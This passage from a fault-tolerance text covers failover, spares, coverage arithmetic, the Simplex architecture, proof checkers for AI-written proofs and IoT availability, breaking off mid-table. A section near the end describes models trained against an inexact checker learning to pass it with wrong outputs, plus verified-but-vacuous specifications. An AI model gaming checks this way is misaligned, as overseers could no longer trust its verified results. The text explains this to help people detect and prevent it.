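Siewiorek and Narasimhan, in *Fault-Tolerant Architectures for Space and Avionics Applications*, advise designers to plan every stage of the response to a failure, because the system will do something at each stage anyway. Suppose the greenhouse has a main controller and a standby. The steps are then:

1. Detect the failure. The main controller sends a message every second, and a watchdog in the standby runs out when the messages stop.
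2. Locate it. The cause could be a dead controller, a broken radio link or a fault in the standby's own receiver. If the sensors still receive the main controller's messages, the controller is probably fine.
3. Isolate the failed part, so that its errors can't spread. The fan and vents start ignoring the main controller's orders.
4. Choose a new arrangement. With one standby there is only one option, but larger systems have many.
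5. Transfer the state. The standby needs the current vent positions, the heating plan for the night and the number of the last order.
6. Resume the service.
7. Readmit or repair the failed part. If the fault was transient, the main controller can rejoin after passing a self-test. Otherwise somebody replaces it.

Butler advises against letting one component switch off another's power, because a fault in the shutdown circuit could remove a healthy component. Ignoring a suspected component's output is safer. But a transmitter stuck on can block a shared cable for every component on it, so some systems put a guard circuit on each transmitter that lets it send only in its own time slot.

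A self-checking pair combines the first three steps. Two processors do the same work, and a comparator blocks their output if they disagree. A second pair then takes over, so there is no need to find out which processor is wrong. This takes four processors and discards a healthy one with every faulty one, but Butler points out that it needs much simpler management software than voting does.

### Hot, warm and cold spares

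Siewiorek and Narasimhan put the time available to detect a failed part and reconfigure at milliseconds for aircraft, hours for commercial computers and days for a spacecraft cruising between planets. A hot spare constantly does the same work as the active unit. A warm spare has power and a loaded program but does little work, and a cold spare is off.

| Spare | Switching time | Wear while waiting | Energy while waiting | Chance that both units fail within 1,000 hours |
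|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Shortest, because its state is current | Same as the active unit | Same as the active unit | 0.91% |
| Warm | Longer, because it must catch up on recent changes | Less | Less | 0.60% |
| Cold | Longest, because it must start up, load its program and receive the state | Little or none | None | 0.47% |

The last column assumes perfect switching, units with a mean life of 10,000 hours, warm spares that fail at 30% of the active unit's rate, and cold spares that can't fail while off. A single unit would fail 9.5% of the time.

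The cold spare's advantage depends on reliable switching. If more than about 5% of switchovers to it fail, a hot spare with perfect switching is more reliable. A cold spare can also be broken for months without anyone noticing, so it needs regular tests.

The two Voyager spacecraft, launched in 1977, used both kinds of spare. The spare computer for attitude control was off, while the spare for command and control was on and monitored the active one.

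### What imperfect coverage costs

A spare is useful only if the system handles the failure correctly. Let R be the probability that a unit works throughout the mission, and let c be the coverage. A pair of active units survives if both work, which has probability R². It also survives if exactly one fails, which has probability 2R(1−R), and the system handles that failure. The reliability of the pair is therefore

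R² + 2cR(1−R).

For units with R = 0.99, this gives:

| Coverage | Probability that the pair fails |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.0001 |
| 98% | 0.0005 |
| 90% | 0.0021 |
| 50% | 0.0100 |
| 0% | 0.0199 |

At 90% coverage, the pair fails about 21 times as often as with perfect coverage, and 95% of its failures come from a single fault that the system mishandled. At 50% coverage, the formula reduces to R² + R(1−R) = R, so the pair is exactly as reliable as one unit, whatever R is. Below 50%, the pair is less reliable than one unit, because two units have twice as many chances to suffer a fault that brings down the system.

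High coverage is hard because every step must work. *Imperfect Fault Coverage* notes that detection, location, isolation and recovery can each fail, and that the fault may then spread and bring down the system despite its spares. If each of the first six steps succeeds 98% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, coverage is only 89% (0.98⁶).

Butler prefers to avoid the word "coverage" because engineers use it in at least four ways. A common requirement is for a built-in self-test to have 98% coverage, which means only that it detects 98% of faults. This figure doesn't measure whether the later steps succeed, so a designer who uses 98% for c in the formula will overestimate the pair's reliability.

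Further spares add little, because they can't help with a failure that the system has already mishandled. Malaiya (2020), in *Reliability Analysis Pt 2*, gives a formula for one active unit with spares that wait their turn. For n identical units, the reliability is

R × (1 + c(1−R) + c²(1−R)² + … + cⁿ⁻¹(1−R)ⁿ⁻¹).

In this arrangement a faulty spare does no harm while it waits. In the active pair, a mishandled fault in either unit is fatal. Extending both calculations to more units gives these failures per million missions, again with R = 0.99:

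| Units | Perfect coverage | 90% coverage, spares waiting | 90% coverage, all units active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 1,090 | 2,080 |
| 3 | 1 | 1,010 | 2,998 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 1,009 | 3,994 |

With more waiting spares, the probability of system failure levels off at about (1−c)(1−R), the probability that the first unit fails and the system mishandles the failure. If the units are all active, each one after the second makes the system more likely to fail. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal redundancies of parallel–series systems in irrelevancy coverage model*, also warn that too much redundancy can reduce reliability when coverage is imperfect.

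The switching equipment can also fail. Malaiya considers three voting units with spares, where each unit has a reliability of 0.9 and every extra unit makes the switching circuit slightly less reliable. By the formula in the slides, the system's reliability is 96.9% with no spares, 99.2% with one, 99.43% with two and 99.36% with three. The optimum is therefore two spares, although the slides give it as one.

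### Monitor, analyse, plan, execute

In a system with many parts, designers often give these decisions to a separate managing system, which observes the managed system and changes it. *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) traces the idea partly to IBM's autonomic computing initiative, named after the part of the nervous system that runs the body without conscious control. The usual design is a loop of four steps that share a store of knowledge, known as MAPE-K. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) illustrates it with a drone:

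- Monitor: collect data on the drone and its surroundings.
- Analyse: decide whether anything needs to change. The drone is running low on energy and might crash.
- Plan: work out the change, which is to abandon the mission and land safely.
- Execute: carry out the plan.

The knowledge store holds what the steps share, such as a model of the system and its current state. The loop can also respond before anything fails. In *A Domain Driven Design Based Reference Architecture for IoT Systems Engineering* (2026), the analysis compares measurements with performance targets, so a service that is only slowing down can trigger a change.

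Keeping the manager separate lets engineers develop and check it independently, but communication with it takes time. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) describes a cheap robot vehicle whose processor is too slow for a separate manager, so its designers gave up the modularity and built the four steps into the vehicle's ordinary control cycle. A faulty part may also do damage while the planner is still working, so it often has to be isolated before the full loop finishes.

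### How a planner chooses: CHARIOT

Suppose the greenhouse has three small computers, A, B and C, with 100 megabytes (MB) of memory each. Only A and B are wired to the fan. A runs the climate program (60 MB), B runs the leak alarm (50 MB) and C keeps records (40 MB). If A fails, the climate program has to move to B because it needs a wire to the fan, but B has only 50 MB free. The planner must first move the leak alarm to C, which has 60 MB free, before starting the climate program on B.

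Pradhan, Dubey and colleagues (2017), in *CHARIOT*, automated this kind of reasoning for edge computing, where small computers near the sensors do the work instead of a distant data centre. CHARIOT represents an arrangement as a grid of zeros and ones, with a row for each program and a column for each computer. A 1 means that this program runs on this computer. The designer describes the functions the system must provide, and CHARIOT turns the description into constraints:

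- every required program runs on exactly one computer;
- programs that communicate run on the same computer or on linked ones;
- the programs on a computer need no more memory and storage in total than it has;
- each computer has the devices that its programs need;
- copies of a program run on different computers, and the number of copies stays above a set minimum;
- nothing runs on a failed computer.

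A general-purpose solver called Z3 then searches for a grid that satisfies them all. To avoid needless disruption, CHARIOT selects the grid that differs from the current one in the fewest places. Each time Z3 finds a solution, CHARIOT has it search for one with fewer changes, until no such solution exists. Comparing the old and new grids gives a list of programs to stop and start.

Pradhan and colleagues tested CHARIOT on a simulated car park with 10 cameras, 10 processing computers and one entry terminal. Ten copies of a program looked for free spaces in the camera images, and the system needed at least seven. The first three processor failures reduced the copies to seven, and CHARIOT did not replace the lost copies. It moved only the two coordinating programs, which had no copies. The fourth failure left six copies, so CHARIOT started another. When the entry terminal failed, no other computer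 could do its job, and the solver Z3 took 1.74 seconds to establish that no valid arrangement existed.

Computing a plan took 48 seconds on average. CHARIOT can also prepare a plan for each possible computer failure in advance, and looking one up took 0.0085 seconds. Preparing plans for all 21 computers took 1,400 seconds, or about 23 minutes, so if a second computer failed soon after the first, a plan might not be ready. Preparing for every sequence of two failures would take about 8 more hours at the same speed.

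These times exclude detecting the failure and starting the programs. The test used virtual machines in a data centre and covered only the failure of whole computers. In a preprint of the paper, Pradhan and colleagues conclude that working out a new arrangement during operation is too slow for systems that must respond quickly, so those systems also need redundant copies. The car park used both methods, with spare copies covering the first failures at once and the planner restoring the minimum when they ran low.

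### Graceful degradation

Now suppose computer C in the greenhouse fails too. The climate program and the leak alarm need 110 MB together, and B has only 100. No arrangement provides the full service, so the system has to provide less. Graceful degradation means reducing the service in planned steps instead of losing all of it at once. The greenhouse might have five levels:

| Level | Service | When the system uses it |
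|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lowest-cost climate control, leak alarm and records | Everything fits |
| 2 | Climate control and leak alarm | There is no room for the records |
| 3 | A simple thermostat (20 MB) and the leak alarm | There is no room for the climate program |
| 4 | Heating on a fixed schedule, and the leak alarm | No temperature reading or estimate is reliable |
| 5 | Gas valve closed and an alarm to the grower | The leak alarm doesn't work |

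With only B left, the system goes to level 3, which needs 70 MB. The leak alarm outlasts the climate program because a gas leak can kill people, while a cold night kills only tomatoes. The designer should settle this order in advance and test every level, including the return to full service. (A later section covers simple controllers that take over from complex ones.)

Spacecraft have a well-established version of this approach called safe mode. After an error, the spacecraft switches off everything inessential, points its solar panels for maximum power and waits for instructions. Siewiorek and Narasimhan add that the spacecraft avoids irreversible actions, such as firing rockets, while its condition is uncertain. Engineers on the ground may then take days or weeks to work around the problem.

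CHARIOT had no such list when Pradhan and colleagues tested it, and they left graceful degradation for future work. A designer could add it by rerunning the planner for each lower level until one fits.

### When reconfiguration causes the failure

Reconfiguration adds complicated logic that runs mostly in emergencies. According to Butler, most of the problems that came up in flight tests of the AFTI F-16, an experimental fighter aircraft, were mistakes in the logic that managed its redundancy. Six kinds of trouble are common:

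| Problem | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Removed units pass all later tests | Wait for several errors in a row before removing a unit |
| Switching back and forth | A job keeps moving between the same two units | Stay with the replacement until it fails; wait longer before each readmission |
| Two leaders | Devices receive conflicting orders | Require a majority to appoint a leader; let its authority expire |
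| Stale state | A returning unit disagrees with the others or has old data | Copy and check the current state before the unit rejoins |
| Cascading overload | Units fail one after another as the load on the rest rises | Keep spare capacity; drop less important work |
| Compromised manager | Orders arrive that no recorded failure explains | Require several managers to approve each order; limit what they can order |

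False alarms use up spares and interrupt the service. Suppose the greenhouse's standby takes over whenever a message from the main controller goes missing. If 1% of messages get lost, that happens 864 times a day. Waiting for three missing messages in a row cuts this to about once in 12 days, but detects a real failure two seconds later. Bursts of radio interference would make false alarms more common. Systems that compare measured values have a similar problem in setting the largest difference to allow. The limit must be tight enough to catch faulty units without making healthy ones look faulty. Butler says finding a good limit takes extensive testing.

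A unit that passes its tests when idle but fails under load can cause endless switching, because it appears repaired each time until the load returns. NASA describes a computer with duplicate memories that avoids needless switching. After an error, the computer corrects the faulty memory from the good one but keeps using the good one until that one has an error.

Two leaders can appear when a network link breaks and each side treats the other as failed. One controller may then open the vents while the other turns up the heating. CHARIOT can run several copies of its manager and elects one to make the plans, but an election alone doesn't stop an old leader that is still running but out of contact. With three managers and a majority rule, only one side of a break can appoint a leader. The old leader's authority should expire unless a majority renews it, say every 10 seconds, and a new leader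 should wait slightly longer than that before giving orders. If the leaders are numbered, the vents can also reject orders from an earlier leader once they have received one from a later leader.

If the main controller returns after an hour with its old record of the vent positions, its first orders may be wrong even though its hardware works. A plan can also be out of date, and one computed before the latest failure may send a program to a computer that no longer works. CHARIOT therefore discards its stored plans and computes new ones whenever the arrangement changes.

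Overload can turn one failure into many. If four servers each run at 80% of capacity and one fails, the other three have to run at 107%. If a second fails under that load, the last two have to run at 160%. To survive f failures among n equal servers, each must normally run at no more than 1 − f/n of its capacity, which is 75% for one failure among four. CHARIOT's memory constraint rules out plans that overload a computer, provided the designer has correctly stated how much memory each program needs.

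The manager can stop or move any program, so an attacker who controls it controls the whole system, no matter how many copies of the other parts there are. The SIFT flight computer distributed this power. *SIFT Study*, a set of lecture slides, explains that SIFT decided when to reconfigure based on errors found when its processors voted on replicated data, and that it used a consensus algorithm to tolerate malicious processes. In the greenhouse, each device could require signatures from two of three managers before it obeys an order to reconfigure. A single compromised manager then couldn't give such an order alone or block the other two from giving one. The leak alarm could also reject any order to shut down its last working copy, whoever signed it.

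## Guard a complex component with a simple checker

Unlike voting, which treats all channels equally, this arrangement pairs a capable component that nobody can fully verify with a small, verified checker. The capable component proposes an output or controls a machine, and the checker accepts or rejects the output, or takes control of the machine. The acceptance test in a recovery block is one such checker. The arrangement suits untrustworthy components because a good enough checker works without any assumption about how often the capable component is wrong.

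The computer scientist Lui Sha called this principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and illustrated it with sorting. Suppose a new sorting program is fast but may contain mistakes. The system runs it and checks whether the result is in order. If it isn't, the system sorts the original list with bubble sort, which is slow but simple enough to verify. For a million items, checking the order takes 999,999 comparisons, while a fast sort takes about 20 million and bubble sort up to 500 billion.

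Checking the order alone is not enough, because a program that returned a million zeros would pass. The system must also ensure that all the original items are still there, for instance by letting the new program swap items but not change them. It also needs a time limit in case the new program never finishes. The output is then correct whatever the new program does, though it may be slow. Sha notes that it would be correct even if a person sorted the items by hand.

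### The Simplex architecture

Machines that act on the physical world are harder to guard, because by the time an order has visibly gone wrong, it may be too late to recover. Sha's answer, described in a 2001 paper, is the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) summarises it as combining two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. An advanced controller normally runs the machine, while a simple, safe controller stands by and a monitor switches between them.

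*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the two controllers don't have to do the same job. A delivery robot's safe controller, for example, might only stop the robot. Such a controller is much easier to verify than a second full version of the advanced one.

The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. Suppose a neural network runs the greenhouse's heating and vents to save fuel. The designer could proceed as follows:

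1. State what must never happen. The temperature must not fall below 5 degrees.
2. Build and verify the safe controller. It closes the vents and turns the heater to full, which takes up to 4 minutes to stop a fall in temperature.
3. Find the worst that the network can do. If it opens every vent on a frosty night, the temperature falls by 0.5 degrees a minute.
4. Work out where recovery is still possible. The monitor reads the temperature once a minute, and the reading can be off by 0.5 degrees.
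5. Set the switching point, and a higher one for giving control back.

If L is the limit, r the fastest fall, d the safe controller's delay, i the interval between readings and e the sensor error, the monitor must switch when the reading reaches

L + r(d + i) + e = 5 + 0.5 × (4 + 1) + 0.5 = 8 degrees.

The checker might return control to the network at 10 degrees, so that the two controllers don't keep alternating. This protects the tomatoes however badly the network performs, provided the five numbers are right and the sensor, vents and heater work. The faster the greenhouse can cool, the earlier the checker must take over. If the vents could cool it by 2 degrees a minute, the checker would have to take over at 15.5 degrees, and the network would rarely be in control on a winter night. The designer could then fit slower vents or a quicker heater.

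### Two neural networks under guard

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, tried the method on two machines. They treated the neural networks as untrustworthy by definition. A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, kept each network apart from the monitor and the safe controller. The networks had no direct access to the motors.

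The first machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm. The controller has to keep the rod balanced upright. Four numbers describe the state x, namely the angles of the rod and the arm and the speeds at which they are changing. Nesti and colleagues calculated a matrix P such that the safe controller can bring the rod back upright whenever

xᵀPx < 1.

The left-hand side is a single number that measures how close the pendulum is to being unrecoverable. The monitor switched to the safe controller when this number reached 1 and back to the network when it fell below 0.1. In one test, a strong push led the network to drive the pendulum towards instability. The monitor switched to the safe controller, which steadied the rod, and the network then took over again.

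Calculating the number took at most 0.4 microseconds, but getting an answer from the network took up to 3,976 of the 4,000 microseconds available. The monitor therefore also checked that the network's answers arrived on time.

This is slightly less than a guarantee. A single bad order could push the pendulum from inside the region to a point beyond recovery before the next check. To rule this out, the monitor must predict the next state and switch if that state lies outside the region, much as the greenhouse calculation allows for the minute between readings. Nesti and colleagues left the prediction out because time was short and their estimate of the region was cautious, and they never saw the problem occur. They also sampled the region's edge in simulation while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The safe controller recovered from every state they sampled, but they acknowledged that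 sampling can't prove it would recover from all the others.

The second machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a 20-metre corridor with two turns. As the rover approached an obstacle, the monitor limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor sent a stop command within its 100-millisecond cycle. In a simulated attack that doubled the network's speed commands to as much as 2 metres per second, the monitor slowed the rover near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a collision.

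Nesti and colleagues had tested the forward limits by driving the rover at a wall at nearly 3 metres per second, its top speed. They made the side limits smaller because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor 2 metres wide. They justified this partly by assuming that the network never commands more than 1 metre per second, an assumption that the attack broke. The rover still got through, but its safety at the sides depended partly on the component that the monitor was supposed to guard against. The paper describes individual runs and gives no failure rates, so it shows that the method can work on such machines but not how often it would fail.

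### Proofs that a small program can check

Mathematical proof suits this arrangement especially well, because finding a proof can take years while checking a fully detailed one is mechanical. In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the user writes a precise statement and its proof, and the software expands the proof into elementary steps. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and established results.

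A language model that often makes things up can therefore write the proof. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Reading it at a line a second for eight hours a day would take about 15 months, but nobody has to, because the checker verifies the proof and the theorem itself is one short statement about whole numbers.

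Trust then rests on the kernel and on the theorem statement, including every definition and axiom it uses. A reviewer should list the axioms, because a proof could assume what it was supposed to prove.

Theorems about software have much longer statements. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the software library behind the messaging app Signal. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. People have to trust only about one line for every 250 lines of proof, but 26,000 lines is still a lot to review. The proofs also don't cover the whole library. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the agents verified a test program for one-to-one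 sessions and messaging.

### What Anthropic proved about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) applies the method to ordinary open-source software. It starts from fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. Fuzzing can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. There are about 10²⁴ different 10-byte inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take 38 million years.

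Claude turned existing fuzz tests into theorems about every input up to a size limit, and Rocq's kernel checked the proofs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes a theorem for each of 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. Each theorem states that the compiled program exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code).

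| | What the proofs cover | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 239 entry points in 123 libraries, some after Claude had fixed bugs | Functions that these entry points never reach |
| Failures | Crashes, memory errors and failed assertions | Wrong answers that trigger none of these |
| Inputs | Every input under 64 megabytes | Larger inputs |
| Processor | Single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V chips | The same code compiled for other chips or running in several threads |
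| Surroundings | A model of Linux with a fixed amount of memory | Cases where real Linux behaves differently from the model |

So a library that decompressed every file into gibberish could satisfy its theorem as long as it didn't crash. But attackers often use memory errors to break into systems, and the theorems rule them out for far more inputs than any test could. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that during this work Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a security flaw in the widely used library libexpat. It says the proofs total about 180 million lines.

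### How many accepted outputs are wrong

Most checkers are less exact than a proof kernel. They let some bad outputs through and reject some good ones. Users need to know how many of the outputs they receive are wrong, which depends on the proposals as well as the checker.

Let b be the share of proposals that are bad, m the probability that the checker passes a bad one, and g the probability that it rejects a good one. Bad outputs that pass make up bm of all proposals, and good outputs that pass make up (1−b)(1−g). The share of accepted outputs that are wrong is therefore

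bm / (bm + (1−b)(1−g)).

With a checker that passes 1% of bad outputs and rejects 5% of good ones, 10,000 proposals give these results:

| Bad proposals | Bad outputs accepted | Good outputs accepted | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 7,600 | 0.3% |
| 50% | 50 | 4,750 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 90 | 950 | 8.7% |
| 99% | 99 | 95 | 51% |
| 99.9% | 99.9 | 9.5 | 91% |

The same checker is excellent in the first row and close to useless in the last. The calculation is simpler in terms of odds, because the checker multiplies the odds that an output is bad by m/(1−g), which is about 1/95 here. When 20% of proposals are bad, the odds fall from 1:4 to 1:380, but when 99% are bad, they fall only from 99:1 to about even. To keep wrong outputs below 1% of what it accepts in the 99% case, the checker can pass only about 1 in 10,000 bad proposals.

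A second checker with the same error rates would achieve nearly that if it erred independently of the first, cutting the share of wrong outputs from 51% to 1.1%. If the second checker passed half of the bad outputs the first missed, the share would still be 35%, so checkers, like copies, need to make different mistakes.

Retrying until an answer passes the checker raises the chance of accepting a wrong one. Suppose a task has no correct answer, and each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the checker. After 100 attempts, the chance that the system has accepted a wrong answer is 63%. Limiting the number of attempts, and reporting failure when they run out, avoids most of this risk.

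Nobody knows b for an untrustworthy component, so the true figure could lie in any row of the table. Only a checker with m equal to zero makes b irrelevant. A sound proof kernel meets this condition for the exact statement it checks, and Sha's sorting system meets it for sorting.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even a perfect kernel checks a proof against the specification, not against what the user wanted. If the specification is too weak, incorrect programs can pass with valid proofs. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle et al., 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list, but whose specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies this specification, so the verifier accepts it.

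Vempaty and colleagues then measured how much the verifier's acceptance meant in practice. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 164 short programming tasks ten times each in Dafny, a language in which a program can include a formal claim about its result for a verifier to prove. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the solutions, but 94.7% of the accepted ones included no claim about the result. Only 1.9% had a claim linked to a separately written specification. The prompt, copied from an earlier project, was partly responsible because its example included no claim. The lack of a link to a specification also doesn't show that a program is wrong, since a few solutions included claims of their own.

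A second experiment, on Rust programming tasks, used a system that rejects any program without the link. On two sets of tasks, 11.5% and 14.8% of the accepted programs still failed hidden tests. These figures estimate how often accepted programs are wrong, and they are far higher than a reader would guess from the word "verified".

People also leave many requirements unwritten. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns bugs that break these implicit rules but rarely cause the crashes and other failures that automated tools detect. Having the model that wrote the program also write the specification or the tests is a weak remedy. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) warns that an agent writing both a program and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both. To guard against this, it has a person review the specification against the published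 standard that the software should follow.

The proof also depends on software outside it. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, the blogger kirancodes tested a compression program that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. One of its main theorems states that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte gives back the original. (A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy this theorem.) In 105 million fuzzing runs, a Claude agent found no memory errors in the verified code. But it found a crash in the unverified code that reads archive headers, and a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every compiled Lean program uses.

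The runtime error was in the calculation of how much space to reserve. The runtime reserved n + 24 bytes to store n bytes, but for the largest possible n, the sum wrapped round to 23, and a file of any length could then overflow the reserved space. A crafted archive of 156 bytes was enough to trigger the error. The result is good evidence for verification where the agents had applied it, but it also shows why an assessor needs a list of everything the proofs assume.

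### Properties that are hard or impossible to check

Some properties of programs are impossible to check in every case. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, somebody could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite, looping forever if the verdict is "stops" and stopping if it is "loops". The checker would be wrong about that program. Henry Rice later extended the result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

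A checker can still be useful if it accepts only the programs it can show to be safe and rejects the rest, including some good ones. In the formula, this keeps m at zero and raises g. The supplier can also send a proof with the program, so the checker only has to verify the proof. *Keel* (2026) does this for eBPF, a system that lets users load small programs into the core of the Linux operating system. Its proof checker runs inside that core and has been formally verified, which leaves less to take on trust.

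Other properties have no exact definition to check. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a gate for changes that AI agents propose to cloud computing systems. The gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but the judgement of whether a change makes sense remains a matter of probability. (Designers often give such judgements to other language models, which a later section covers.)

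A check can also be as hard as the task. Suppose a model plans a route for the van that delivers the grower's tomatoes to 19 shops. A checker can add up 20 distances to confirm that the route is shorter than 100 kilometres, but to confirm that it is the shortest possible, the checker must rule out about 6 × 10¹⁶ other routes. Doing this efficiently would require the same sophisticated methods as a good planner, so the checker would no longer be simple and might well make the same mistakes. The usual solution is to check a weaker but still useful property, such as whether the van visits every shop and gets home before its driver's shift ends.

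### When there is no safe state

Rejecting an output helps only if the system has something acceptable to do instead. The rover could stop, but an aircraft in flight can't. A car that brakes hard on a motorway may cause the crash it was trying to avoid. In the greenhouse, closing the gas valve is safe during a leak, but on a January night it leaves the plants without heat.

If no single action is always safe, the safe controller has to do more and becomes harder to verify. The pendulum's safe controller has to keep balancing the rod, so it needs working sensors and a working motor the whole time. Another option is to restrict the advanced controller to situations where a safe action exists. Aviation rules similarly require twin-engine airliners to stay within a set flying time of a suitable airport, so that they can land if an engine fails. The restriction reduces efficiency somewhat even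 when nothing goes wrong.

The designer of a software agent can often create a safe state by delaying the irreversible step. For example, the agent can edit a copy of a database, which can be discarded if the checker rejects the changes. If the agent edits the original, rejecting a command partway through may leave the records half converted, which can be worse than letting it finish.

### Generators that learn to pass the check

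The 1% error rate in the table applies to ordinary bad outputs and no longer holds if the generator learns what the checker misses. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever the checker accepts its output. On very hard tasks, as in the last row of the table, the checker accepts more than ten wrong outputs for every correct one. Most of the rewards then go to wrong outputs that the checker misses, and the model produces more of them.

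Suppose this training raises the share of bad outputs that pass the checker from 1% to 30%. Even on easy tasks, where 20% of proposals are bad, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 0.3% to 7.3%. The checker hasn't changed, and its old test results would still look excellent. Searching through many attempts for one that passes can have a similar effect without any training.

Such pressure is less of a problem when the check is exact. A model that trains against a proof kernel with a fixed, well-chosen theorem can pass only by finding a real proof, unless the kernel has a bug. If the model can also choose the theorem, the easiest way to pass is to prove something trivial, so the model must not control the specification. The Google DeepMind agents, for example, had to prove their results against already approved specifications.

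When a checker is inexact, the developer can keep a second test out of training and use it only for measurement, as Vempaty and colleagues did with hidden tests. If the share of accepted outputs that fail this second test rises during training, the model is probably learning to exploit the checker. The developer should then fix the flaw in the checker and measure again on new outputs, because the model's earlier mistakes no longer represent its current ones.

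## A worked design for an Internet of Things system

The Internet of Things (IoT) consists of physical objects, such as thermostats, door locks and street lights, that contain sensors or motors and communicate over a network. *Dependability for the Internet of Things* (Boano, Römer and colleagues, 2016) contrasts it with the traditional Internet, whose powerful servers stand in air-conditioned data centres. IoT devices are cheap, often run on batteries and share their radio frequencies with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Many are also exposed to sun, damp and intruders.

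Heat alone can cut a radio link. Boano and colleagues report that when two sensor devices warm up from 5 to 55 degrees, the signal between them can weaken by 10 decibels, to a tenth of its power. To save energy, such devices sleep most of the time and wake briefly to listen. If the signal is below a fixed threshold, the device doesn't detect it and goes back to sleep, so the link fails although both devices work. In the greenhouse, the afternoon sun would weaken the links of all three sensors at the same time.

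Attackers benefit from the large numbers of similar devices. In 2016, the Mirai malware took over more than 400,000 connected devices and used them to flood other computers with traffic (Ratasich, Khalid and colleagues, 2018, *A Roadmap Towards Resilient Internet of Things for Cyber-Physical Systems*). Owners also keep adding, updating and removing devices. Power and Kotonya argue in *Complex Patterns of Failure* that much of the existing fault tolerance for the IoT copes badly with such changes because it suits only one architecture or one kind of fault.

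### A model with failures, attacks and repairs

Applied to this situation, Kharchenko's template gives the goal of a "Dependable Internet of Undependable Things". Kharchenko and Odarushchenko describe building it with redundant devices and links. In *Conception and Application of Dependable Internet of Things Based Systems*, Illiashenko, Kolisnyk and colleagues (2020) develop the idea further. They want designers to consider software defects and attacks together with breakdowns, and to choose protective measures by weighing acceptable risk against cost.

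To calculate availability, they use a Markov model. It lists the states a system can be in and gives a rate for each move between them, and these rates do not depend on how long the system has been in a state. The simplest case is a device that is either working or failed. If it fails at rate λ and engineers repair it at rate μ, failures and repairs balance in the long run when λA = μ(1−A), where A is the availability. Therefore

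A = μ / (λ + μ).

A gateway that fails once per 1,000 hours of operation and takes 5 hours to repair has λ = 0.001 and μ = 0.2, so its availability is 0.995.

The model of Illiashenko and colleagues has 22 states and covers a server, a router, a firewall and the power supply. In one sequence it covers, the firewall fails, an attacker brings down the power system, and the operators switch to solar panels or a diesel generator. The availability is the total probability of the states that count as working, so it depends on which states the modeller counts. Illiashenko and colleagues count the time spent switching to a backup router as working time, but not the time spent switching to a backup server.

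If engineers have patched the firewall and the busy server fails once per 1,000 hours, the model gives an availability of 0.9999925, or about 4 minutes of outage a year. For an unpatched firewall, the paper prints two different values, which correspond to 16 and 23 minutes. These outage times are low partly because the model has no states for sensors, their batteries or their radio links.

The model also uses constant rates for failures, attacks and repairs, and leaves out how removing a vulnerability changes those rates. Assuming constant rates is fairly harmless for a single device, because its long-run availability depends only on the average times to failure and repair. But the assumption can be badly wrong for redundant copies. Three sensor batteries that the grower fitted on the same day will run flat within weeks of each other, whereas the model would spread their failures over years.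 Attacks also cluster, since an attacker who has found a way in will probably use it again.

### A gas-leak shut-off, step by step

Suppose the greenhouse needs a system that closes the gas valve when there is a leak. A gas sensor sends its readings by radio to a gateway, a small computer that decides whether to close the valve. An outage is any period when a leak would not make the valve close. The availability figures below are illustrative.

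With one of each part, the system works only if all four do:

0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.999 = 0.9644.

It is out of action for 3.56% of the year, or 312 hours, and would miss about one leak in 28. The designer can then improve the largest contributor, recalculate and repeat:

1. The radio link causes most of the outage. With a second, independent path, both are down only 0.04% of the time (0.02²), and the system's outage falls to 143 hours.
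2. The sensor is now the worst part. Three sensors with a two-of-three vote reduce the total to 59 hours.
3. The gateway comes next. A pair with 95% coverage has an availability of 0.99948, which brings the total to 19 hours.

| Part | Outage with one, hours a year | Improved arrangement | Outage afterwards, hours a year |
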